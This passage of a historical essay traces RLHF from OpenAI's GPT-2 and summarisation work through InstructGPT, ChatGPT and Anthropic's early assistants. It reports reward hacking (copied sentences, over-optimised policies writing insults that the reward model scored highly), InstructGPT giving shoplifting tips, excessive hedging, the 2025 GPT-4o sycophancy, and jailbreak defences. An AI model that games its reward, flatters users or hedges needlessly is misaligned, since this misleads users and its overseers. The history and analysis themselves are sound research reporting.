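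But this can't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. OpenAI's researchers read the human summaries and found them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing the work, gives the likelier reason. Labellers want to work quickly, and checking whether a summary has been copied is much quicker than checking whether it is good. The reward model learned this shortcut from their answers, so the policy learned to copy sentences.

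This is the same kind of failure as when the robot hand fooled its evaluators by hovering in front of an object. The team could have seen signs of it in the agreement rates. Two authors picking the best of four Reddit summaries chose the same one 61% of the time. An author and a labeller agreed 38% of the time by one figure in the paper and 46% by another. Guessing would give 25%.

The online set-up made poor labelling hard to catch in time. Labellers typically returned answers in about 30 minutes, and by the time Scale AI's checks had identified a careless worker, some of that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model. Drops in quality often became clear only after a run had finished. The software was also fragile, because labelling, reward modelling and reinforcement learning ran as one system and a bug in any part broke all of it.

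It isn't clear how much it helped to collect labels during training (online). In the main comparison on Reddit posts, labellers preferred the online model 64% of the time over one trained on labels collected in advance. But they also preferred a model trained on 30,000 labels to the one trained on 60,000, by 60% to 40%, which is hard to explain except as noise. The team couldn't measure how much results varied between runs because repeating runs with human labellers was expensive.

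### A bug that reversed the goal

One episode from the project has become well known. While reorganising the code, someone on the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so that the policy sought out whatever the reward model disliked. Normally this would have produced gibberish, because flipping the whole expression also turns the KL penalty into a bonus for drifting away. But the same bug flipped the sign of the penalty as well, and the two errors cancelled there. The policy was now maximising

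−r − β log(π/π₀),

which means writing fluent English that labellers would hate.

The instructions for the positive-writing task told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota assembly line stop production, so that a labeller could halt a run if something was badly wrong.

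### A parallel result in Darmstadt

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) reached a similar result on summaries in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, which they put online on 3 September 2019, 16 days before OpenAI announced its own result. Most of them were at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany, and two were at Bar-Ilan University in Israel.

"Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries" made the same complaint about ROUGE as OpenAI's researchers and measured the problem. For individual summaries, ROUGE's correlation with human ratings was below 0.3. The paper's learned reward, which used Google's pretrained BERT model to process the text, had a correlation of about 0.5 and didn't need a human-written summary for comparison.

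They used an existing set of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, in which five crowd workers had rated each summary. They turned the ratings into pairs in which one summary had the higher score, then used the same Bradley-Terry formula and loss as OpenAI. Training the network to predict the ratings directly worked slightly worse.

Then they used the learned reward in reinforcement learning. Their first system built summaries by selecting sentences from the article. Five readers rated its summaries of 30 articles on a scale from 1 to 3, and the average was 2.52, against 2.27 for the better of two earlier systems. Their second system selected sentences and then rephrased them, but they applied reinforcement learning only to the selection step. Three readers rated 20 of its summaries at 2.20, against 1.75 for the same system trained on ROUGE. The tests were small, but the differences are large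 enough to take seriously.

There was no KL penalty, perhaps because a system that only chooses sentences has less need of one. It can't drift into strange text the way a model that writes every word can.

The best evidence for independent invention is the reference list, which doesn't include the 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind. The group traced its ideas to inverse reinforcement learning, to work by Julia Kreutzer and colleagues on improving machine translation from human ratings, and to its own earlier research on interactive summarisation, including a 2018 system that combined preference learning with reinforcement learning. It could plausibly have reached the same method from these sources without drawing on OpenAI's work. But the 2017 paper had been public for two years, and it may have influenced the group without being cited.

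The two groups' reading overlapped. Ziegler and colleagues also cite Kreutzer's translation work and two papers that Gao and the Darmstadt group published earlier in 2019. Those two papers can't have been the origin of OpenAI's project, which started in 2018 and grew out of the Atari work.

The work of Böhm and colleagues is fairly good evidence that people outside OpenAI and DeepMind could arrive at the central idea of learning a reward from human judgements and then using it to train a text system. It is much weaker evidence that anyone else would have arrived at the recipe that later spread, in which a large pretrained model writes the text, the KL penalty keeps it near its starting point, and people compare its own outputs. OpenAI's researchers released code, a small 124-million-parameter model and some of their human labels, but the code covered only the simpler case where all labels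 are collected before training.

### Better labels for the second attempt

Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. Stiennon and colleagues submitted the team's next paper on 2 September 2020. Christiano later described it as polishing the 2019 result until it seemed ready for use in products. The paper used the same basic method as the 2019 work with larger models, but much of the new effort went into the labels.

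The labellers in the 2019 project had often given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were average, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the post that accompanied the new paper. This time the team hired about 80 contractors through outside vendors and paid them by the hour, which removed much of the reason to look for shortcuts. The researchers spent a lot of time reading summaries themselves before explaining what they wanted. They trained new contractors, answered questions in a shared chat room, held one-to-one video calls, and kept checking whether the contractors' choices matched their own.

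Labellers and researchers now agreed 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. By that standard, the labellers were doing about as well as anyone could on a question with no single right answer. The 77% isn't directly comparable with the 38% or 46% from 2019, because labellers now chose between two summaries instead of four, so guessing alone would give 50%.

The team also gave up online collection, as the 2019 paper had recommended. They sent out a large batch of comparisons, trained the reward model and then the policy on everything collected so far, and sampled the next batch partly from the improved policy. Labellers still saw fairly recent outputs, which partly addressed the Pong problem, but they no longer had to return answers within half an hour. The parts of the system could also run separately, so one could fail without stopping the others.

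A third change was to give the value network, the part of PPO that estimates how much reward to expect, its own parameters, separate from the policy's. The team started it as a copy of the reward model. If the value network and the policy share parameters, early updates to the value network can damage the policy's ability to write. The 2019 team had a related problem when it tried to combine the policy with the reward model. The policy trained on two million outputs and the reward model on at most 60,000 choices, and the team couldn't find a way to keep both good at once.

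The policy also now started as a model already trained to imitate human summaries, which probably helped reduce copying. When the team tried this in 2019, the resulting model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts, compared with 71% for the main model. But its summaries were accurate in only 11 of 30 cases, and labellers preferred the main model's by 80% to 20%. Starting from imitation wasn't enough until the labels and the underlying models had improved.

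### A small model beats a large one

The new dataset had 64,832 comparisons, all on Reddit posts. The team stopped training on news articles because copying an article's opening sentences produces too good a summary for the task to be a demanding test.

Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate, 43% of the time. So feedback improved quality more than a tenfold increase in size did, at least on this task. The result was also commercially interesting, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

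The figures are lower than the 96% from 2019 and much more believable, but some of the gain came from length. Labellers tended to like longer summaries, and the policy learned to make them as long as the rules allowed. Labellers preferred the larger 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones 70% of the time. OpenAI put this at 65% after correcting for length, so length accounted for about a quarter of the model's lead over an even split.

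The models also did well on news articles, which they had not been trained to summarise. Stiennon and colleagues describe the models' summaries as nearly as good as the human-written ones. With a correction for length, labellers' ratings were higher for the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries than for the human-written ones. This is some evidence that the model had learned something general about summaries and not just the conventions of Reddit.

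But beating the human summaries was a modest standard, because the Reddit ones were notes that people added to their own posts rather than careful professional work. Labellers gave the model's summaries a perfect overall score on a seven-point scale 45% of the time, and they still found inaccurate statements. The team also didn't test spending the same money on excellent example summaries and training a model to imitate them, so the experiment can't show that comparisons were the best use of the budget.

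By this point, training required a lot of computing power. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one specialised processor for most of a year.

### When a higher score meant a worse summary

The team wanted to know how far they could optimise a policy against the reward model before the model's scores stopped reflecting the quality of the summaries. They trained several policies with different values of β, which set the penalty for moving away from the starting point, ranging from strong to weak. Labellers then judged the summaries from each policy.

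Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people's approval stopped rising, though the reward model still predicted improvement. With still more, the summaries got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of the human-written ones.

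In one example, a 28-year-old man asked in a post whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. A moderately trained policy summarised the post sensibly. An over-trained one began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and went on to insults and swearing. The reward model rated this highly, presumably because no labeller had been given anything like it to reject.

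Ibarz and colleagues had found the same pattern in Atari with a frozen reward model. The 2019 language paper had shown something similar, but with a review classifier as the reward. Here the reward model had learned from careful human comparisons of the same kind of text it scored, and it still failed under enough optimisation. Optimising ROUGE instead did not solve the problem, because people liked the resulting summaries less.

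Unlike an Atari game, a summary has no true score to check against, and the reward model's score keeps rising after quality starts to fall. The team therefore had to ask people to read the results to choose a good value of β.

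## OpenAI turns the method into InstructGPT and ChatGPT, 2020 to 2026

Once the summarisation work seemed ready for products, some of Christiano's team began applying the method to the models OpenAI sold. The company had released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in 2020. Customers used it through an API, which let their software send text to the model and get text back. Like other pretrained models, GPT-3 continued text instead of following instructions.

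Ryan Lowe, who co-wrote the summarisation paper, eventually led the production work, which Christiano says became a separate team. Others in the group started on tasks whose results people need AI help to judge, such as summarising whole books. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike came from DeepMind to take over the alignment team.

Several people who knew the method stayed. Jeff Wu had co-written the 2019 and 2020 papers on language models and was a primary author of the InstructGPT paper. Lowe and Long Ouyang had worked on the 2020 paper. Ouyang and colleagues also thank Daniel Ziegler, the 2019 paper's first author, for discussions and help with infrastructure. The InstructGPT paper lists Christiano as a primary author, so the project was probably well under way before he left.

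Ouyang and colleagues took their goal of making models helpful, honest and harmless from a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and others at Anthropic, the company that former OpenAI staff had founded. They also thanked Anthropic's Jared Kaplan and Ben Mann for comments.

### Where the prompts came from

The team wanted to train on the kinds of requests customers make. But customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so labellers had to write the first ones. Some were arbitrary tasks, some included several worked examples, and some were based on uses that companies had described when applying for API access.

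OpenAI used these to train an early InstructGPT by imitation alone. It put the model on the Playground, a web page where customers could try models, and collected what customers typed. A recurring notice told them that OpenAI might use their text for training, and the team left out text from customers' own products. They took at most 200 prompts from any one user, dropped near-duplicates and removed personal information from the training data. They tested the models only on prompts from customers whose text they hadn't trained on.

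| Dataset | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What labellers added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 | Mostly labellers, some customers | An example answer |
| Reward model | About 33,000 | Labellers and customers | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 | Customers only | Nothing |

Customers asked for a piece of writing in about 46% of their prompts in the reward-model data. Another 12% were open questions, 11% were requests for ideas and 8% were chat. Only 4% were requests for summaries, the task on which OpenAI had developed the method. More than 96% of the data was in English.

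### Forty labellers and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 labellers through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Prompts could cover any subject, including sensitive ones, so candidates first took a screening test. The researchers checked whether candidates agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and graded the candidates' own answers to delicate prompts. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. OpenAI couldn't legally select contractors by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge, and used the replies to choose a team that covered a broad range of them.

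Of the 19 labellers who answered a later survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, about as often as the researchers had on the 2020 summaries. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one labeller rank the answers to each prompt, so most of the data couldn't show whether labellers disagreed.

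While collecting training data, the researchers told labellers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations they reversed the order, because the latter two were what they really cared about. As a result of this mismatch, InstructGPT offered several tips when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The researchers left refusals for later work, partly because a model that learns to refuse might also refuse innocent requests.

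### Overfitting, and a reward model smaller than the policy

Rankings were a quick way to collect comparisons, but the reward model at first overfitted to them, fitting its examples too closely and predicting new choices badly. When a labeller ranks nine answers, each answer appears in eight of the 36 resulting comparisons. The team had shuffled all the comparisons together, so the model trained on the same answer many times in a single pass through the data. The team then processed all the comparisons from one prompt together and averaged the loss over them. This stopped the overfitting and saved a lot of computing, because the model had to process each answer only once.

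OpenAI trained policies of all three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted choices better, but its training was less stable, and reinforcement learning with it would have required much more compute.

The team also tested whether a reward model could predict the choices of people who hadn't helped to train it. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained on data from four and tested on the fifth. The reward model predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers it had trained on. So it had learned more than the quirks of particular labellers, though all the labellers had passed the same screening test.

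In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy generated 256,000 answers, or about eight for each prompt. The KL penalty strength β was 0.02. Answers were poor when the team removed the penalty or raised β to 2.

### Mixing in the original training data

The first models trained this way did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of language ability. Ouyang and colleagues called such a loss an "alignment tax". They worried that developers would have a reason not to make models follow people's wishes if doing so also made the models less capable.

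Their remedy was to keep training the policy on some of GPT-3's original text during reinforcement learning. The policy then maximises

average of [r − β log(π/π₀)] over its own answers + γ × average of log π(text) over the original text.

The first part is the usual penalised reward. The second increases when the policy assigns a higher probability to text from GPT-3's training data, and is weighted by γ, which the team set to 27.8. For each answer it wrote, the policy also trained on eight passages from this data, which doubled the training time. OpenAI called the method PPO-ptx. In the paper, "InstructGPT" usually refers to this version.

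A stronger KL penalty would have been simpler, but even at 100 times the normal strength, the losses remained and the reward fell sharply. The losses probably remained because the penalty only applies to answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills those prompts rarely use.

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with no worked examples in the prompt. Higher is better.

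| Test | GPT-3 | Imitation only | PPO | PPO with original text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Translation from French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The mixture recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation, and beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It hardly helped on DROP, but the model trained only by imitation had lost almost as much there, so reinforcement learning can't fully explain the loss. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the DROP scores were 35.3 for GPT-3, 35.9 for imitation, 27.8 for PPO and 33.3 for the mixture. In that setting, reinforcement learning did cause the drop, and the mixture recovered most of it.

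### Labellers prefer a model 100 times smaller

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. To give GPT-3 a better chance, Lowe and his colleague Diogo Almeida each spent an hour looking for text to put before the customer's prompt that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. Almeida's version won, but even with it added, labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

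They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full GPT-3, with 175 billion. The 2020 project had found a similar result for summaries with a tenfold difference in size, but this difference was more than a hundredfold and the result held across a wide range of tasks. Training the largest InstructGPT with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

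Most of the judges had also supplied training data, which could have biased the results. But OpenAI recruited a second group of judges who had supplied none and hadn't taken the screening test, and their preferences were about the same. The results were also similar on prompts that customers had written for the ordinary GPT-3.

The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public collections favour tasks a computer can score, such as classification and question answering. These tasks were only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

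Results on safety were mixed. When a task required the model to use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, and about as many when it didn't. When the prompt asked for offensive text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions. It was no less biased than GPT-3.

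It also made silly mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers suspected they had caused this excessive hedging by telling labellers to reward humility about what one knows. The reward model may have learned to favour hedging in general.

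### The text-davinci models

OpenAI released InstructGPT in January 2022, but some models sold under that name were trained without reinforcement learning. The company later published an index of its models for researchers, which listed text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 as products of FeedME, a simpler method that didn't use a reward model. Labellers rated a model's outputs from 1 to 7, and OpenAI trained the next model to imitate the outputs with a perfect score, along with answers written by people.

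OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model and released it in November 2022, a few days before ChatGPT. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 belonged to the GPT-3.5 family, an improved successor to GPT-3, while text-davinci-001 was a version of GPT-3.

Comparing 002 with 003 is therefore the closest thing to a public test of what reinforcement learning added to OpenAI's products. Christiano said he had seen head-to-head comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. But OpenAI warned in its index that it had trained different models on different data, using the best it had at the time, so some of the improvement may have come from newer data.

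### John Schulman's team builds a chatbot

The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) traces the chatbot to WebGPT, a December 2021 project in which OpenAI used human feedback to train a model that searched the internet and wrote answers. WebGPT had 18 authors, according to the notes to John Schulman's interview on the podcast TalkRL. Five of them, including Schulman, Wu and Ouyang, also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, and another, Christina Kim, went on to work on ChatGPT. The team liked WebGPT's conversational interface and gave GPT-3.5 a similar one.

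Schulman had earlier led the work on PPO. Manke describes him as the leader of the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also credits him with leading ChatGPT's creation.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT much as it had trained InstructGPT. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, said in Heaven (2023), *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that the team had added conversational data and "tuned the training process a bit". According to OpenAI's launch announcement, human trainers played both the user and the assistant to write conversations for the model to imitate. Fedus said this data had a big positive effect.

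After that, a large group of people compared responses. According to Leike, the criteria included those from InstructGPT, such as truthfulness, and new ones for an assistant. ChatGPT was supposed to ask a follow-up question when a request was unclear, make clear that it was an AI system, and refuse tasks it shouldn't do. InstructGPT's training had put helpfulness first and left refusals for later, so what people rewarded had changed substantially, while the algorithm was much the same.

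The labellers also shaped ChatGPT in ways that OpenAI hadn't planned. Leike said that its well-known opening, "As a language model trained by OpenAI", wasn't in any instruction. Labellers ranked answers containing it highly, and Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, thought they did so because they considered it good practice not to pretend to be something you're not.

The team considered releasing a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, but Schulman argued for a general one. About 50 friends and relatives of staff tried a prototype, and Fedus recalled that roughly 10% used it every day. GPT-4 was already in development, and some people wanted to wait for it. Fedus and Kim told The Verge that Schulman cast the deciding vote for an early release, with support from the chief executive, Sam Altman.

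In an internal poll, most employees guessed that ChatGPT would attract 10,000 to 50,000 users. It launched on 30 November 2022 and passed a million users within five days. Leike told Heaven that the team didn't understand why it had spread so fast, because the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Schulman said that ChatGPT scored about the same as earlier models on standard benchmarks but was easier to use and better at working out what people wanted.

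After the launch, the team worked to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's limits. They used one chatbot to attack another and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. Schulman said he had underestimated how much people would care about the politics of ChatGPT's answers, and that better choices in collecting training data might have reduced the problem.

### How much did RLHF matter to ChatGPT?

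In early 2023 Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. Some people concerned about AI safety thought the research had done harm by making AI more profitable and speeding up its development. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum on such questions, argued this in reply.

Habryka argued that RLHF deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success because it was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT's effect on AI research was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment. He also doubted that anyone else had been about to do the same thing. Among other laboratories focused on making AI more capable, he wrote, only Anthropic had its own RLHF system, and he discounted it because many of its staff came from OpenAI.

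Christiano thought RLHF had made little difference to ChatGPT, and that training the model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He put more weight on the chat interface, the free and easy access, and two years of progress in language models that the public hadn't noticed. He also thought RLHF was coming anyway, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and would have built RLHF or something equally good. Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an independent example, because he thought Schulman was partly motivated by safety too and might have been talked out of it.

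The builders' accounts support Christiano on one point, that RLHF clearly wasn't the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT also had a better base model, new conversational data and a new interface.

The InstructGPT experiments offer less support for his claim about imitation. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to a model of the same size trained only on example answers about 73% of the time, a large gap. But that model had only about 13,000 examples, and OpenAI didn't test how well it would have done if the whole labelling budget had been spent on examples. FeedME, which added highly rated outputs, was a stronger form of imitation, and the gap between text-davinci-002 and 003 seems to have been smaller.

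Average preferences may also miss what matters most to a company. Other participants in the debate suggested that RLHF might improve typical answers only a little but do much more to prevent terrible ones, which could decide whether a chatbot is fit to release. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing Chat, which became hostile to some users in early 2023, guessing that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter replied that Microsoft might have trained it badly, because text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA also lacked RLHF but didn't repeat themselves the way Bing Chat did.

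InstructGPT doesn't settle this either. In its toxicity tests, the imitation-only model was the least toxic, although labellers liked its outputs least. But Agarwal said ChatGPT had learned to refuse many requests automatically from training on human preferences. OpenAI hasn't published the right comparison, which would be between two chatbots with the same base model and labelling budget, one trained with RLHF and one without, under attack from real users.

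The dates are more useful for judging whether RLHF was coming anyway. Anthropic described an assistant trained with RLHF in April 2022, and in September DeepMind described Sparrow, a dialogue agent also trained with RLHF. At least two other laboratories therefore had working systems before ChatGPT appeared, and Habryka was wrong to mention only one.

His point about independence holds up better, and it applies to DeepMind as well. DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, and Geoffrey Irving had moved there after starting OpenAI's work on language models. So the dates show that OpenAI's lead was short, but not how long the method would have taken to appear if the people behind the 2017 and 2019 papers had never worked on it.

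There is some evidence on that from elsewhere. Böhm and colleagues combined a learned reward with reinforcement learning in 2019, apparently without drawing on OpenAI's work, but only for summaries and on a small scale. Google described LaMDA in January 2022, so a large company was already building a capable chatbot with simpler methods. This fits Christiano's view that, in the most likely world without RLHF, cruder methods would have worked just as well. Habryka could reply that GPT-3 had been available for more than two years before ChatGPT (he put it at one and a half), and that Google hadn't turned LaMDA into a comparable product.

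Labs that adopted RLHF after November 2022 all knew it had worked for ChatGPT, so their adoption doesn't show what would have happened without OpenAI. Still, the evidence makes it likely that someone else would have released a chatbot trained with RLHF within a year or so. It is much less clear what would have happened without the whole group of researchers who began the work.

Christiano and Habryka ended up disagreeing less than they had at first. Christiano estimated that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed very advanced AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks.

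### Thumbs-up as a reward

The InstructGPT paper had warned that the people who supply feedback may not want what is good for the user. One of its examples was a business that wants a model to keep people on its platform as long as possible. In 2025 OpenAI ran into a related problem with feedback from the users themselves.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. On 2 May, the company wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that users' ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

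Before the release, OpenAI's usual evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether people liked the answers. OpenAI's labellers had misled it in a similar way in 2019, when they rewarded copied sentences. OpenAI (2025) discussed both the sycophancy incident and RLHF in a podcast that July with Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer.

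OpenAI has published far less about how it trains its later models than it did about InstructGPT. In April 2025 it released o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason at length before answering. Their system card (a document on a model's training and safety) says their training data included information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades AI developers on openness, quotes this sentence and gives OpenAI 0 for disclosing how it acquires data. The sentence confirms that people still contributed to training, but not whether they wrote answers, compared them or did something else.

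The GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, gives more detail about how OpenAI addressed sycophancy in training. OpenAI took conversations resembling those on ChatGPT, scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. The card doesn't specify whether people or another model assigned the scores.

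## Anthropic's founders rebuild the method, 2020 to 2026

Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. By April 2022 the company had trained its own chat assistant with RLHF. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) prepared for this by testing simpler ways of improving a language model and studying how to train reward models, but it did not use reinforcement learning. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) then applied the whole method to a model with 52 billion parameters.

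### More of the GPT-3 team than of the RLHF team

Both Anthropic papers share authors with earlier work at OpenAI, but the overlap is uneven.

| Earlier paper | Its authors who also wrote both Anthropic papers |
| --- | --- |
| RLHF on games and robots, 2017 | Dario Amodei, Tom Brown |
| RLHF on GPT-2, 2019 | Dario Amodei, Tom Brown |
| RLHF on summaries, 2020 | Dario Amodei |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Amanda Askell, Jack Clark, Tom Henighan, Jared Kaplan, Ben Mann, Sam McCandlish |

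Stiennon and colleagues name six main contributors to the 2020 summarisation paper besides Christiano: Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Daniel Ziegler, Ryan Lowe and Chelsea Voss. None of the six co-wrote either Anthropic paper. Brown and Mann had helped with the project, but their part was training and evaluating the pretrained models it started from.

According to the contribution statement in the 2022 paper, Amodei led the efforts to build and test the reinforcement learning infrastructure, and Brown led the engineering, including the design and stability of the reinforcement learning systems. Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse built the infrastructure and implemented PPO, and Yuntao Bai ran most of the RLHF experiments. Amodei and Brown had earlier experience of RLHF. Jones, Ndousse and Bai, who wrote much of the code, had not co-written any of the papers in the table, so they were new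 to RLHF as far as author lists show.

Anthropic also stayed in touch with people who knew OpenAI's system well. Askell and colleagues thank Christiano for discussions, and Leike and Wu for comments on a draft. Bai and colleagues thank all three and Jacob Hilton for feedback on theirs. All four co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Comments on a draft usually come too late to affect how a system works. The discussions with Christiano may have mattered more, but neither team describes what was discussed.

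### Reasons for starting with simple methods

Kaplan, who had commented on OpenAI's 2019 paper before it came out, conceived and led both projects. Both papers explain fairly openly why the company took up this work. Askell and colleagues argue that anyone who can try to solve alignment directly needs a good excuse for not doing so. Researchers had one until large language models gave them general-purpose AI systems to study. Askell's team wanted to establish a baseline for current models first, then find out whether it would hold for more capable ones. If they kept failing, the failures would at least show which problems were hardest and give a reason for more caution.

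They defined an aligned model as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these words partly because they are easy to remember, and admitted that the three qualities can conflict.

The team described human feedback as complex and potentially costly, so it wanted to learn what simpler, cheaper methods could achieve and save feedback for the goals they couldn't.

The simplest method was a prompt. Kaplan and Catherine Olsson wrote 14 fictional conversations, totalling about 4,600 words, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. When these are placed before a user's question, a pretrained model tends to continue in the same manner. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, and larger models did so more reliably.

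A long prompt takes up space and computing power every time someone uses the model. Training the model to imitate the 14 conversations would avoid this, but it teaches something different. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list doesn't expect to see 64 at the start of a new text, though it will pick up the pattern once someone starts counting. The team wanted a model that always behaved as if it had just read the prompt. They called their solution context distillation, and its loss is

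loss = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X)).

Here C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p is the model in training. At each point in the text, the original model predicts the next token with the prompt included, and the model in training learns to make the same prediction without it. The trained model was almost as good as the prompted one, which contractors preferred in about 53% of comparisons.

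The contractors' ratings rose steadily with model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, but hardly changed from 13 billion to 52 billion. Askell and colleagues didn't believe that the two largest models were equally good. They blamed the contractors' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly. OpenAI had similarly blamed hurried labellers in 2019 when its summariser copied text.

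### When comparisons beat imitation

A prompt can only steer a model towards behaviour it has learned to imitate. A model that imitates helpful people may, for example, offer to book a flight even though it can't. The team therefore tested when it is worth training on comparisons instead.

Anthropic's researchers took nine kinds of data in which one answer was better than another. For each, they trained one model to imitate the better answers and a second model, using the same loss as OpenAI's reward models, to give the better answer a higher score. Then they checked how often each model identified the better answer.

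The scoring models did much better than the imitators at summarizing, everyday common sense and judging how pleasant a situation is, where quality comes in degrees, and their lead tended to grow with model size. The two methods did about equally well where an answer was simply right or wrong, as with computer code that passes or fails its tests. Scoring models have an advantage on graded data because they can learn from all the examples, while an imitator must either train on only the very best, which are few, or learn to copy mediocre ones too.

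This was encouraging for RLHF, because most of what people want from an assistant is a matter of degree. The team expected that a model which struggles to recognise good answers will also struggle to learn to produce them, so progress on reward models should carry over to reinforcement learning. The result for right-or-wrong tasks is less certain, because other researchers had found that a scoring model did help with mathematics problems. Askell and colleagues suggested that the results differed because those researchers had only thousands of training problems, whereas Anthropic's models trained by imitation had already learned from millions of Python files and were therefore hard to improve on.

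### Practising on Stack Exchange and Reddit

Good human comparisons are expensive, so the team tried to reduce how many they needed by adding a stage between ordinary pretraining and training on the final comparisons. In this stage, which they called preference model pretraining, they trained the reward model on millions of pairs from public websites. The pairs came from Stack Exchange, where users vote on answers, from Reddit comments, and from Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism.

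The extra stage helped even when the final task had little to do with the practice data. With only 500 final comparisons, it clearly improved models with more than about a billion parameters but didn't seem to help smaller ones. The benefit shrank as the number of final comparisons grew.

The training worked best when the team threw away some of the information in the rankings. If users preferred answer A to answer B, the team labeled the answers and trained the model to score "good: A" above "bad: A", and "bad: B" above "good: B", rather than to score A above B. This improved accuracy on the final tasks by about 5 percentage points with 500 comparisons and 2 points with 5,000, probably because a model trained on rankings learns a firm order of merit from one website and has to unlearn it when the next task uses a different one. An experiment with artificial data supported this explanation.

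### Asking for better answers and for worse ones

The 2022 project collected feedback through a chat window. A crowdworker wrote a message, the system showed two replies, and the crowdworker picked one and continued from there. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons.

Bai and colleagues collected two datasets this way. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the better reply. For harmlessness, the workers tried to get the model to misbehave, for instance by helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers collected the comparisons in three batches, each with a better source of replies than the last.

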